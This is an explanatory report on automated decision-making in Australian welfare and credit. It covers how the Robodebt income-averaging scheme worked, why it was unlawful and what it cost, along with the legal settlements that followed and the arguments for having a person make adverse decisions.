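# Human Review of Automated Decisions about Benefits and Credit, and the Lessons of Robodebt

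## Automated decisions and the ways a person can be involved

Automated decision-making is the use of a computer system to make a decision about a person, or to produce an output that in effect settles it. Governments use it to calculate benefits, compare records and raise debts, and lenders use it to approve or refuse credit. Australian government agencies have made automated decisions since 2001, according to Government News' *Government watchdog updates ADM guidelines*, and in 2023 some 275 public bodies in the state of New South Wales reported having such systems, 77 of them in local government. The full extent of the practice is harder to establish. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported in 2026 that Australia's information regulator had examined the websites of 23 federal agencies with authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed doing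 so.

Much of the debate about automated decision systems is about who looks at a decision, when, and with what power to change it. In Australia, that debate draws heavily on Robodebt, a scheme that raised 794,000 unfounded welfare debts against 526,000 people, according to *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026). A Royal Commission, Australia's most formal kind of public inquiry, reported on the scheme in 2023.

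### What counts as an automated decision

Official definitions of automated decision-making are broad. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates complaints about federal agencies. Its guide for those agencies, *Automated Decision-making* (2025), covers any computer system that automates part or all of an administrative decision. This includes software that makes the decision, recommends one, summarises a file, or gathers facts by data-matching, which means comparing records held by two bodies to find discrepancies about the same person. The *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel (OPC), which drafts federal legislation, gives almost the same list.

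Carney, a scholar of welfare law, uses a narrower definition, under which a system must effectively replace the human decision, not just aid an official. This is closer to what most people mean by an automated decision, but it is harder to apply because the same software can aid one official and replace another. For example, software aids an official who reads the file before consulting its recommendation, but it effectively replaces one who confirms hundreds of recommendations a day without opening a file.

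Australian privacy law avoids the difficulty by not distinguishing between programs that make decisions and programs that inform them. From 10 December 2026, many organisations must explain in their privacy policies where they use computer programs to "make or inform" decisions that significantly affect people's rights or interests, according to *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026) from the OAIC, the information regulator. HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* notes that the duty can cover ordinary software even where a person makes the final decision.

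A consequential decision is one with legal or similarly serious effects on a person. An adverse decision is a consequential decision that goes against the person: a refusal, a cut, a cancellation or a debt.

A man who has lost some of his working hours reports his income, and software calculates his benefit payment for the fortnight. The decision is consequential because he pays rent from that payment. It is adverse if the software cuts or cancels the payment. An overpayment can also harm him because it can later become a debt.

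A welfare debt begins with money the agency has already paid. The agency compares the earnings a recipient reported with tax office records, finds a discrepancy, concludes that it paid her too much and demands the overpayment back. The decision is adverse to her from the start. It may also concern earnings from years ago, so she may no longer have the payslips that would prove she reported correctly.

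The third case is a loan application. A lender's software estimates how likely the applicant is to repay, and the lender refuses anyone whose score falls below a cut-off. Unlike the woman with the debt, the applicant loses nothing they already have, and they can try another lender. But a refusal can still leave someone without a car, and they can lose their job as a result.

### Fixed rules and predictions

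Software can reach these results in two ways. A fixed-rule system applies instructions that people wrote in advance. The Commonwealth Ombudsman gives the example of a program that calculates a rate of payment from a formula in legislation. The same inputs always produce the same figure, and anyone with the formula and the inputs can redo the calculation. If the figure is wrong, somebody wrote a bad rule, coded the rule incorrectly, or supplied wrong data.

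A predictive system derives its scoring rule from past cases, so nobody has to write the rule by hand. A lender, for example, gives a program the records of earlier borrowers, including who repaid and who did not. The program finds the combinations of features that went along with default and scores each new applicant by how closely they resemble the borrowers who defaulted. These methods are usually called machine learning. Statisticians at the University of Wollongong, in a submission to the Royal Commission, describe them as fundamentally statistical and say it is possible only "to varying extents" to work out which factors matter most. A refused applicant may therefore get only a partial explanation, or no useful one.

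Unlike fixed rules, predictive systems can also go wrong by learning the wrong patterns from past data. Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter of a Senate inquiry's report on artificial intelligence, includes evidence about a recruitment tool that Amazon built from past résumés, most of them from men. According to that evidence, the tool discriminated against women who applied for technical jobs. In the same chapter, Australia's corporate regulator describes credit scoring that draws on social media activity and mobile phone use, and warns that opaque systems make it hard to challenge a refusal.

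Robodebt used fixed rules, not machine learning. It took a person's annual income from the tax office and averaged it into fortnightly amounts (Lazarus, 2023, *Automation, uncertainty, and the Robodebt scheme*). The Royal Commission called the system "extremely rigid" because once people had coded the rules, nothing would change until someone intervened (quoted in iTnews, *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*).

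Anton van den Hengel, who directs a research centre in Adelaide, objected to the talk of artificial intelligence that followed the Commission's report on Robodebt. In the Centre for Augmented Reasoning's *ROBODEBT NEEDED MORE AI, NOT LESS* (2023), he argued that automation magnifies the impact of human decisions "but they remain human decisions". Carney classes Robodebt as automated decision-making because software raised the overpayment notices without human decision-makers. These views conflict less than they seem to, since people chose the rule but nobody considered the individual cases as it was applied. The difference between fixed rules and AI does matter for credit, because Robodebt is direct evidence about fixed rules at scale and bears on predictive loan scoring only by analogy.

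Some decisions depend on objective criteria, such as a person's age or earnings, while others need judgement. OPC's examples of the second kind include whether someone is "a fit and proper person" and whether someone has made reasonable efforts. In 2004 the Administrative Review Council, a federal advisory body, said that systems that make decisions themselves are generally suitable only for the objective kind. The Commonwealth Ombudsman still advises agencies to get independent legal advice before automating discretion. The worry is that a program will apply one preset answer where Parliament wanted a person to weigh the circumstances.

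### Where a person can stand in the process

Suppose an employer's records list one job twice, under two trading names, so a woman who earned $30,000 in a year appears to have earned $60,000. The welfare agency's software compares this with what she declared, computes an overpayment and prepares a letter demanding repayment. At what points could somebody stop the error?

If the agency has a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve or make each decision before it takes effect, a caseworker could catch the error before the letter goes out. The caseworker might notice that the two jobs have identical pay dates and ring the employer, and the woman would never learn that anything had gone wrong. This is the only arrangement in which someone looks at her file before she suffers any harm, provided that the caseworker really does look. It is also the most expensive, since the agency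 pays for equally careful review of all the files that contain no error.

A second possibility is that somebody monitors the system and can step in, but nobody reads individual files. The monitor watches for patterns, such as a doubling of debts since last month or repeated complaints that mention the same employer. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommends using complaints data for this purpose. A monitor who sees a pattern can pause the letters and protect everyone still in the queue. It may be too late for the woman, because a pattern becomes visible only after the error has affected a number of people. An error that affects only her may never show up in the totals.

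Under review on request, the system decides, and a person reviews the decision only if the affected person asks. Any error is therefore corrected after the letter arrives, if at all. The reviewer has an advantage over the caseworker because the woman can explain that she only ever had one job. But she must first understand that the letter is wrong, know that she can dispute it, and then do so. Whether the agency collects the money in the meantime depends on its rules. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended "a clear path" to review for people affected by automated decisions, and plain-language notice that an agency is using automation.

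People can also set the rules before launch and audit the results afterwards. A designer could require the software to flag any two jobs with matching pay dates, and a tester could run old cases through it to see whether the flag works. This would stop the error for everybody at once. After launch, an auditor could check a random sample of finished cases by hand. The Law Council of Australia recommended audits of this kind to the Senate inquiry, with particular attention to groups who cannot easily get legal help. The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. An audit comes late for the people in the sample, but it can find faults that no one has complained about.

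An agency can combine these roles, and reformers often want it to. Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 that would set one standard for the federal government. In her announcement of the bill, *ADM Bill 2026* (2026), she promises "mandatory human oversight and override for high-risk decisions" and a fast right to review.

A person can also be legally responsible for an automated decision without taking part in it. OPC tells agencies that a law authorising automated decisions must nominate a natural person, usually a minister or the head of a department, who bears ultimate responsibility. The law then treats that person as having made the decision, which gives a court or tribunal someone to hold to account. But the minister need not see the woman's file, and so will not be able to notice the duplicate job.

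### When a check counts

To stop an error in an automated decision, a person must be involved at the right point in the process and have an override, which is the power to replace the system's result with a different one. In Australia, for example, trained assessors collect information about older people, and the Integrated Assessment Tool then classifies each person to set their level of home-care funding. iTnews reported that in many cases people whose health had deteriorated were given a lower level of support than before, and that the assessors could not override the result.

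A review is meaningful if the reviewer has the authority, information and time to change the result. British regulators use a similar idea to decide whether a decision counts as automated. According to the law firm Stevens & Bolton's summary of their guidance, the reviewer must have real authority, understand the basis of the output and be able to challenge it, so rubber-stamping does not qualify. Another firm's commentary, Burges Salmon's *The Data Use and Access Act 2025*, notes earlier guidance that the human involvement "should come after the automated decision has taken place" and must concern the actual outcome, so typing in the data does not count.

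Even a reviewer with all these powers may fail to use them because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it to be wrong. The caseworker with the duplicate job on the screen may see the matching pay dates and approve the debt anyway, assuming the computer has already accounted for them.

Merits review is a fresh decision on the facts and the law by another official or a tribunal. It starts when somebody applies, so it is a form of review on request. The reviewer can decide that the woman earned $30,000 and owes nothing. A court that reviews legality instead decides whether the agency acted within its powers, and may send the case back. Carney observes that Australia relies on merits review more heavily than on court action or on checks before a policy begins.

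### Why agencies and lenders automate

The most obvious reason to automate these decisions is their volume. Human services make up around a third of government spending in Australia, and Carney names efficiency and restraint on spending as a key driver of automation. If a caseworker had spent twenty minutes on each of the 794,000 Robodebt debts, the work would have taken about 265,000 hours, or roughly 150 people working full time for a year. Proper checks, with calls to employers and requests for old payslips, would have taken longer. Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023) recall in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* that the scheme's promoters expected it to save billions of dollars. Lenders face the same problem on a smaller scale, because paying a loan officer for an hour can use up much of the profit on a small loan.

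Faster decisions through automation can help applicants as well as the institution. Someone who has just lost a job wants the first payment this week, and a borrower may lose a purchase while waiting for an answer.

Automation can also make decisions more consistent, because a program applies one rule to everyone. Two caseworkers can read the same payslip differently, or treat the same applicant differently because of bias. Van den Hengel told the Senate inquiry that machine bias is also easier to expose than human bias, because one can test a machine for it. But the ARC Centre of Excellence on Automated Decision-Making and Society told the same inquiry that attempts to control bias in a system's outputs had not yet proved effective.

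When a rule is wrong, applying it consistently repeats the error. A careless caseworker's mistakes are limited to their own cases, but a fault in the design or operation of an automated system can produce "a very large number of incorrect or invalid decisions", as the Commonwealth Ombudsman warns, and correcting them can take a great deal of time and money. The features that make automation attractive therefore also make its errors worth catching early, but each person added to catch them reduces the speed and savings. If there isn't enough careful human attention to cover everything, governments and lenders must decide whether to focus it on every adverse decision before it takes effect, on the cases of people who ask for review, or on the system itself.

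## How Robodebt worked and what it did

Before Robodebt, Australia's Department of Human Services (DHS), which paid benefits through a service called Centrelink, compared recipients' declared earnings with tax records. Its officers carefully reviewed only about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment. Robodebt was the government's attempt to recover money from the rest. The plan that Cabinet approved in 2015 covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. Reviewing them at the earlier rate would have taken about 43 years.

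### What the caseworker used to do

An officer who opened one of the 20,000 files first looked for anything in it that explained the discrepancy, then contacted the recipient. If that did not settle the matter, the officer could use powers under social security law to make the employer give more specific details of what it had paid. DHS might raise a debt only after these checks. Officers sometimes averaged a person's income, but in limited circumstances, and often with the recipient's agreement that the average matched their actual earnings.

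Robodebt removed most of this work. DHS treated the employer's annual figure as the main evidence of earnings and could raise a debt from it without confirming it with the employer or the recipient. The department expected most cases to run online from start to finish, and its savings depended on that. The Royal Commission found that staff deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters so that recipients would have to use the website. Compliance officers also had instructions to direct people to the website.

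The department also began to look back about five years instead of reviewing one year at a time. Officials seem to have assumed that hundreds of thousands of old discrepancies meant that a great deal of money was owed. The Royal Commission rejected this reasoning because a discrepancy is not necessarily an overpayment, and because officers had already reviewed the most promising files from each of those years, which had probably yielded most of the money. In 2016 Parliament removed a six-year limit on court proceedings to recover welfare debts. The Commission later recommended restoring the limit.

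### From tax record to debt notice

The new process had six steps.

1. The tax office gave DHS the income that each employer had reported for a person over the financial year, which in Australia runs from July to June.
2. Software compared this figure with the earnings the person had declared to Centrelink, which calculates benefits by the fortnight.
3. Where the two differed, DHS sent a letter telling the person to go online and confirm or explain the employer's figure.
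4. If the person did not reply, agreed with the figure, or gave details that did not explain the discrepancy, the software divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights in the period. This is income averaging.
5. Wherever the averaged amount was higher than a recipient may earn before their benefit falls, the software calculated an overpayment. DHS then raised a debt, to which it could add a 10% penalty that it called a "recovery fee".
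6. DHS collected the money. It took deductions from people still on benefits and required everyone else to arrange repayments. Those who did not respond could face debt collectors or lose their tax refund.

A person could therefore end up with an averaged debt either by ignoring the letter or by agreeing with it. Someone who logged on, recognised the employer and saw a correct total for the year would naturally confirm it. Nobody warned them that the software would then spread that total over fortnights when they had not worked.

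Many others never saw the letter. DHS wrote to former recipients at the postal address or online account it had on record, which could be years out of date. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people made contact, so the department had reason to expect most cases to end in averaging. By 27 January 2017 it had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who went through the online system.

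The letter also shifted the burden of proof. Previously an officer had to gather evidence that a debt existed, but now the recipient had to gather evidence against it. This could mean finding payslips from five years earlier, although DHS's website had told people to keep them for six months. Some employers had closed or would not help, and some people did not want to tell a former boss that they had been on benefits. Recipients also could not check the department's arithmetic, because the debt notices did not explain it.

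The system also had ordinary software faults. It sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, counted the same earnings twice when it failed to match an employer's name, and treated some allowances wrongly. DHS had not tested the screens on users before launch. But even without these faults, Robodebt would have produced false debts, because it relied on averaging people's income.

### A worked example

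This example uses a simpler income test than real benefits do. A woman works from July to December and earns A$1,200 in each of 13 fortnights. She then stops work, starts a course and claims a student benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights of the financial year, truthfully reporting no income during that time. She can earn up to A$150 a fortnight, called the free area, without losing any of the benefit, and each dollar above that reduces it by 50 cents.

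Her income for the year is A$15,600. Divided by 26, that is A$600 a fortnight.

| | July to December (13 fortnights) | January to June (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | A$1,200 | A$0 |
| On benefit | No | Yes |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$600 | A$600 |
| False overpayment per fortnight | None, because she received no benefit | A$225 |

The A$225 is half of the A$450 left after subtracting the free area from her averaged income. Over 13 fortnights, this adds up to a false debt of A$225 x 13 = A$2,925, though she owes nothing. A 10% penalty would bring it to A$3,217.50.

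The result depends on the employment period her employer reports, which the student may never see. If the employer reports that she worked only from July to December, the software spreads her A$15,600 over those 13 fortnights, calculates the correct A$1,200 a fortnight and finds no debt. But employers could report the whole financial year as the period worked, and when they did, the software averaged the income over the whole year.

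Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns exactly A$600 every fortnight. For someone who is on benefit all year with uneven pay, it makes errors in both directions. Suppose a man earns A$600 in one fortnight and nothing in the next. His benefit should fall by A$225 in the first fortnight and not at all in the second. Averaging assigns him A$300 in each, which reduces his benefit by A$75 twice. He appears to owe A$75 for the second fortnight, but over both fortnights averaging would take A$75 less from him than the correct rule. The student gets no such offset because she was not claiming anything while she earned, so averaging only moves income from her time off benefit to her time on it.

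### Whom averaging misjudges

Averaging would have been a tolerable shortcut if most recipients had steady incomes all year. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, examined how steady their incomes were for the Commission in his *Report to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) and summarised the results in The Conversation. He used government data on people who received any of five benefits between 2010-11 and 2018-19. Recipients of those benefits made up around 91% of the people whose records DHS reviewed between 2016 and 2019.

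Few people on benefits who also had earnings had a stable income across a financial year. The share was below 3% for people on youth payments and around 5% for those on Newstart, then the main unemployment benefit, or Austudy, a student benefit. For parents on benefits, it was between 5% and 10%. Among people whose income varied, more than 90% had periods when it differed from their average by more than A$100 a fortnight, and more than 80% had periods when it differed by more than A$200.

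Many people also claimed for only part of a year, like the student in the example. About 783,000 people were on Newstart at the start of 2015-16, but nearly 1.2 million received it at some point during that year.

Whiteford's figures describe recipients in general, not only those who received letters. Averaging probably worked even worse for the people who received letters. Comparing a full year's pay with the earnings someone declared while on benefit tends to pick out people who worked before or after they claimed, even if they declared every dollar correctly.

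Whiteford also objects that averaging worked against the government's own policy. Since 1980, Parliament had amended social security law more than 20 times to encourage recipients to take part-time and casual jobs, which are the jobs with uneven pay. The departments had no excuse for assuming that incomes were continuous and stable, since, as Carney notes, they already held data that contradicted this.

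### From the 2015 pilot to November 2019

Officials had reason to doubt the method before the scheme began. In late 2014, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services (DSS), which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In February 2015 the Minister for Social Services, Scott Morrison, signed a brief that mentioned the need for legislative change, and agreed that officials should develop both the proposal and that change. By 3 March the draft proposal for Cabinet stated that no legislation was necessary. It did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would stay the same. The Royal Commission did not find it credible that anyone closely involved could have believed the plan had changed so much since February.

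The government put the scheme in its May 2015 budget, as part of a package that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Services Australia, as DHS is now called, lists four versions of the programme after the first pilot:

- **PAYG Manual Intervention Process (2015 to 2016).** "PAYG" stands for Pay As You Go, the tax office's name for the employer data. Staff handled cases by hand, but they already relied on the employer's figure when a recipient did not respond.
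- **Online Compliance Intervention (from July 2016).** DHS moved the process online for a limited group in July and for everyone in September.
- **Employment Income Confirmation (from February 2017).** This version followed the first wave of public criticism.
- **Check and Update Past Income (from September 2018).** This was the last version.

In September 2016, DHS began sending 20,000 letters a week. The last part of the limited release had involved around 1,000 people. DHS now contacted about as many people in a week as its officers had previously investigated in a year. It expanded the programme without a proper evaluation of the pilot or the manual programme.

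By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts, some of whom had first heard of the debt from a collector. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare organisations, had written to the minister in December to explain the problem with averaging and to object that DHS was charging penalties without establishing that it had reached the person. The Commission considered that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at this point. Ministers instead defended it in the media and maintained that the way the department assessed income had not changed.

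The online system did not deliver the planned labour savings. The Commission called it "an abject failure" because DHS had to bring in large numbers of temporary staff to handle enquiries. The department also overestimated the number of debts and their average size. Averaging nevertheless continued after each redesign, an investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman and several tribunal decisions against it. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts solely from the employer data.

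Sources give different dates for the scheme because they count from different events. The Royal Commission dates it from a pilot in April 2015. The Federal Court of Australia's summary of *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the class action about the scheme, dates it from July 2015. Accounts that begin in 2016 count from the online version. Most sources give November 2019 as the end date, although the last version of the programme formally continued until May 2020.

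### The legal flaw

The Social Security Act 1991 bases a person's benefit on their actual income in each fortnight, because people need help when they have no money coming in, and good wages from six months earlier may already be spent. An average does not show what someone earned in any particular fortnight, so on its own it cannot show that the agency overpaid them.

Carney finds three legal errors in the scheme. DHS used average income where the law required actual income. It made recipients disprove their debts, although DHS was responsible for proving them. It also failed to apply the correct standard of proof, so its decisions lacked real evidence.

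In 2017 a DSS lawyer advised that DHS could act on averaged income "as a last resort" if a person had been given the chance to provide better information and had not taken it. Officials later told the Ombudsman that averaging was the best available evidence in such cases. But a person's failure to reply is not evidence of what they earned in a particular month. To stop people escaping a debt by ignoring its letters, DHS could have required their employers to provide better evidence.

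Lawyers outside the two departments did not accept the argument. In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz gave DSS draft advice that averaging was not permissible. DSS never had the advice finalised and did not act on it. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, was slightly less strict, advising that averaged data could support a debt, but only if further evidence showed that the person had earned a consistent income over periods that exactly matched those the employer had declared. On Whiteford's figures, very few recipients could have met that condition.

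The government conceded the point in a case brought by Deanna Amato. Much like the student in the example, Amato had worked full-time for the first half of a financial year, then stopped to study and claimed Austudy only for the second half. Centrelink averaged her pay over the whole year and raised a debt of A$2,754. It sent the letters to an old address, according to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019). She found out about the debt when Centrelink took her entire A$1,709 tax refund, InnovationAus reported. A recalculation showed that Centrelink had overpaid her by A$1.48, according to SBS's *Government defeated in landmark robo-debt test case*.

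Centrelink cancelled the debt in September 2019, two months before the hearing, but Amato continued with the case. In court submissions held by Victoria Legal Aid, her lawyers pointed out that the department had not really evaluated the fortnightly earnings she had reported or asked her employer to confirm its figure. Before Robodebt, an officer would have done both. The government admitted that it had relied only on the annual figure, spread evenly over the year.

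On 27 November 2019 the Federal Court made orders that both sides had agreed to. According to the orders, as quoted in The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court*, the decision-maker "could not have been satisfied that a debt was owed" in the amount claimed. The government also conceded that the penalty and the seizure of the refund were unlawful. Information Age's *Court finds robodebt unlawful* quotes the orders as describing the conclusion that Amato owed a debt as "irrational, in the requisite legal sense", which means that no reasonable decision-maker could have reached it on the evidence.

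The government conceded Amato's case, so the court never heard a contested argument about averaging. The government had also avoided one earlier in 2019, when another recipient, Madeleine Masterton, challenged her debt and DHS recalculated it to zero in the hope of ending the proceedings.

### The harm

The Commission counted 794,000 debts against 526,000 people, or about three debts for every two people. An earlier Senate committee report, *Accountability and justice* (May 2022), estimated that the government had raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The Commission's total was almost the same, at A$1.751 billion, so the two reports differ mainly in the number of people, perhaps because they defined the scheme's boundaries differently. Both reports also give a figure of 381,000, which is the number of people from whom the government collected money.

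None of these counts shows how many people owed nothing. A debt was unfounded if DHS had no lawful evidence for it, but some people with unfounded debts had been overpaid. Casual earnings are difficult to report by the fortnight, and the Commission accepted that mistakes could be hard to avoid. DHS never established who had been overpaid or by how much. The Commission could not say how many of the debts DHS recovered were too small to cover the cost of collecting them.

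People paid anyway, some because they could not find the evidence to defend themselves and others because they were in no state to look for it. The Commission recorded that people "took out loans, depleted their superannuation, or used credit cards" to pay, as quoted in Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare*. Superannuation is Australia's system of retirement savings, so some of them will be poorer in old age. Those who disproved a debt went through a slow and stressful process to do so. The Commission also found that the scheme "made many people feel like criminals".

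Some people died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The Commission heard evidence from mothers who had lost children in this way, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The press had reported one young man's suicide by January 2017, almost three years before the government stopped averaging. These individual cases do not provide a total. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and a count of everyone who died after receiving a letter would include many unrelated deaths. The testimony does establish that the demands reached people who were already in serious distress, and that the government had early warning of this.

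### Refunds and the first settlement

On the day the government announced the end of averaging, a group of current and former recipients began a class action. It is named after Katherine Prygodicz, a Sydney woman whom the government had twice pursued for a debt of more than A$14,000, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government could not defeat one of the class action's central claims, that it had unjustly enriched itself by keeping the money. The government then announced that it would refund what people had paid on every debt based wholly or partly on averaging and cancel any unpaid amounts. About 381,000 people received A$746 million in refunds.

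The first settlement was meant to compensate people for having gone without their money, which refunds did not do. The parties reached it in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to start, and Justice Murphy (2021) approved it in June 2021 in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*. The government agreed to pay A$112 million, including legal costs, as interest to some class members, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.

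Most people received very little from this. *Robodebt class action settlement proves monetary compensation not an essential ingredient* (Williams, McEwan and Carter, 2021) notes that almost a third of the class received no payment. Among the roughly 400,000 people who did, 54% received less than A$300 and a quarter received less than A$50, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*. The payments were small because they were interest on modest sums over two or three years, regardless of how much trouble the debt had caused.

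### The second settlement

The Royal Commission changed the legal position by uncovering what officials had known. Its evidence supported a claim of misfeasance in public office, a civil wrong that officials commit when they harm someone by exceeding their powers, knowingly or with reckless indifference to whether they are doing so. Members of the class appealed against the first settlement. Robbie (2025) reported in *‘Largest class action settlement in Australian history’ poised for approval* that the government had agreed in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

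On 23 June 2026 Justice Beach set aside the original settlement and approved the new one in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The judgment's summary headings include "fiasco in public administration" and "ministerial incompetence". About 125,000 registered people will share the A$475 million, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That averages A$3,800 each, though amounts will vary. Several class representatives will receive between A$20,000 and A$25,000 for their years of inconvenience.

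News reports also give the settlement as A$548.5 million, which includes the compensation and up to A$13.5 million in legal costs. The remaining A$60 million is presumably for running the payment scheme, since Neilson (2025) reported in *Australia's largest class action settlement to be assessed despite objections* that the court had earlier wanted an independent check on both the legal and the administrative costs. The company that funded the litigation is still disputing its payout and appealed in August 2026, according to Caulfield (2026) in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*.

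Centrelink may count compensation as income and cut a person's benefits. In September 2026 Parliament passed a law to prevent this. OPAX's page tracking the bill, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026), records that it became law on 18 September, eight days after its introduction. The law keeps the compensation out of the income tests for social security and veterans' benefits, and stops the government from recovering part of it under its usual compensation rules.

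The September law does not deal with income tax, although headlines described the payments as tax free. The Department of Social Services' *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax* says a separate income-tax exemption will follow, which the government proposes to legislate before the end of the 2026-27 financial year. Gordon Legal, the law firm in charge of the payments, expected to start making them before the end of 2026, so some people may receive their compensation before the exemption is law.

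### What the scheme cost

SBS News puts the cost of Robodebt to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure matches the sum of A$1.751 billion in refunded and cancelled debts, a first settlement of A$112 million and a second of A$548.5 million, but these are different kinds of cost. The government cancelled about A$1 billion of the debts before anyone had paid them, and refunded another A$746 million that it had taken unlawfully. The two settlements, which total A$660.5 million, paid for compensation and litigation costs.

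Murray and colleagues give a much lower figure of A$565 million, which dates from 2023 and so leaves out the second settlement. Money magazine reports that government agencies spent A$971 million on the scheme. The A$406 million difference between the two figures is probably what the government counted as savings. If so, the A$565 million is the net loss on a measure that officials had told Cabinet would bring in A$1.1 billion.

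## The view that a person must make adverse decisions

One way to use limited human attention is to have a person make every adverse decision before it takes effect. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) sets this rule for software that helps distribute humanitarian aid. The software may queue cases for people to review, but it "may not reject anyone on its own". Nowak still accepts that aid agencies with shrinking budgets cannot set priorities by hand at the scale required, and wants the machine to do the work "while a person judges".

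Supporters have four separate reasons for wanting a person to decide, and each reason asks something different of that person.

### Four arguments for a human decision-maker

The most practical argument is that a person can notice facts the system has no field for. Suppose an agency's software suspends a woman's payment because she missed an appointment. She was at the hospital with her son, but the form only records whether she attended. A caseworker who rang her would find this out. The agency could add a field for hospital visits, but the next person may have missed an appointment because a flood closed the road. Designers cannot list every relevant fact in advance, and they often learn of a gap only after it has led to a wrong decision.

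This argument holds only if the caseworker contacts the person affected. A caseworker who sees only the data the software used can learn little that is missing from those data. Before Robodebt, officers could find errors because they contacted recipients and employers. The unrecorded fact must also be able to change the result. If the law sets a payment by formula and the inputs are correct, even a sympathetic caseworker cannot change it.

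A second argument is that someone must answer for the decision. Nowak wants the final decision to stay with "a human one can ask 'why?'". The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) places responsibility on the public institutions that design and use these systems. But an institution can accept general responsibility even if nobody in it can explain a particular debt. Making a minister legally responsible doesn't solve this problem, because the minister doesn't know the reason for the debt either.

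A caseworker who has examined a person's file could explain the decision to them. But it would be unfair to make the caseworker answer for the policy as well, since a junior official who applies a bad rule as instructed can be blamed in place of the people who wrote it. Accountability therefore requires someone senior to answer for the rule and someone who knows the case to explain the result.

The argument from dignity would apply even if software made fewer mistakes than caseworkers. On this argument, an institution that takes away someone's income owes them consideration by a person who can understand what the loss means. Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues (2026), in *Personal Data as a Human Right*, object to using data in a way that "reduces persons to datapoints", and defend "the irreducibility of dignity to mere calculation". A caseworker may know what it is like to be short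 of rent, and so can understand what refusing a claim would mean for the claimant, even if they still refuse it.

It is less clear how far this duty extends. Citizens can expect consideration from their government, which has power over them and may be their only source of support. A lender has no general duty to lend, so it is harder to argue that it owes every credit card applicant the same attention. Some claimants would also prefer a prompt, correct payment to a later one decided by a thoughtful official. The legal scholar Aziz Huq argues that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision may serve people better than a right to a human one.

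Finally, staff who see cases can report signs of a wider problem. An officer who meets three former students in one week, all with debts for months in which they had no work, may suspect that the method is wrong. The officer can tell a supervisor or a union, and this may protect thousands of people whose cases the officer never sees.

The alarm argument does not require a person in every case, because enough staff reading enough files would notice the same pattern. An alarm also works only if someone with power listens, and the lawyers who doubted income averaging before Robodebt began did not stop the scheme.

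### The one-sided rule

Under the one-sided version of the rule, software may approve a case or put it in a queue, but only a person may refuse it. The reasoning is that the loss from a wrong approval usually falls on a large institution that can absorb it, while a wrong refusal harms someone who may have no other income. Nowak argues that technology can change work quickly where a mistake means a wasted trip, but "where a mistake costs a person their aid, it must change slowly".

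The rule also directs human attention to the cases where the arguments above apply, since few people who get the payment they asked for feel that somebody should have considered them more carefully.

This rule is hard to apply, partly because many decisions are neither a plain approval nor a plain refusal. For example, the Integrated Assessment Tool sets funding levels, and an agency could call any of them an approval, even one far below what the person needs. The rule therefore has to treat a result as adverse if it gives the person less than they asked for or less than they already had.

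A queue can also amount to a refusal. If an agency has money for 1,000 households and ranks 3,000, the lowest 2,000 get nothing, although no one has rejected them. Nowak describes Novissi, a programme in Togo that used mobile-phone data to find the poorest 29% of households. In its rural evaluation, it missed 53% of the households it was meant to reach. That was fewer than the 55% to 67% that the geographic methods available to the government would have missed, but a family ranked too low still got nothing. To prevent refusal by delay, the rule needs a deadline after which a person must decide any case still waiting.

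Approvals can also cause harm, since an overpayment can become a debt and an automatic loan can go to someone who cannot repay it. The rule may also affect how people review the remaining cases. If software has already approved the easy ones, everyone left in the queue is under some suspicion, and a reviewer may come to treat refusal as the normal result.

### Who holds the view now

Few campaigners ask for a person to make every adverse decision. When the Australian Human Rights Commission welcomed an investigation of the Integrated Assessment Tool in April 2026, it called for "effective human oversight, transparency and review". It also raised concerns about whether the agency was prohibiting human reviewers from overriding the tool. The Commission was asking for people to have real power over automated decisions, which is a weaker demand than having them make each adverse one. Kate Chaney's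 bill reflects a similar position, and a separate bill concerns the override in aged care.

Australia's public-sector union went further in September 2026 and called for a halt to automation of this kind. The union is protecting jobs as well as defending a principle, but its members would also notice a faulty system from the inside. People with Disability Australia, a national organisation of disabled people, also wants people to make adverse decisions.

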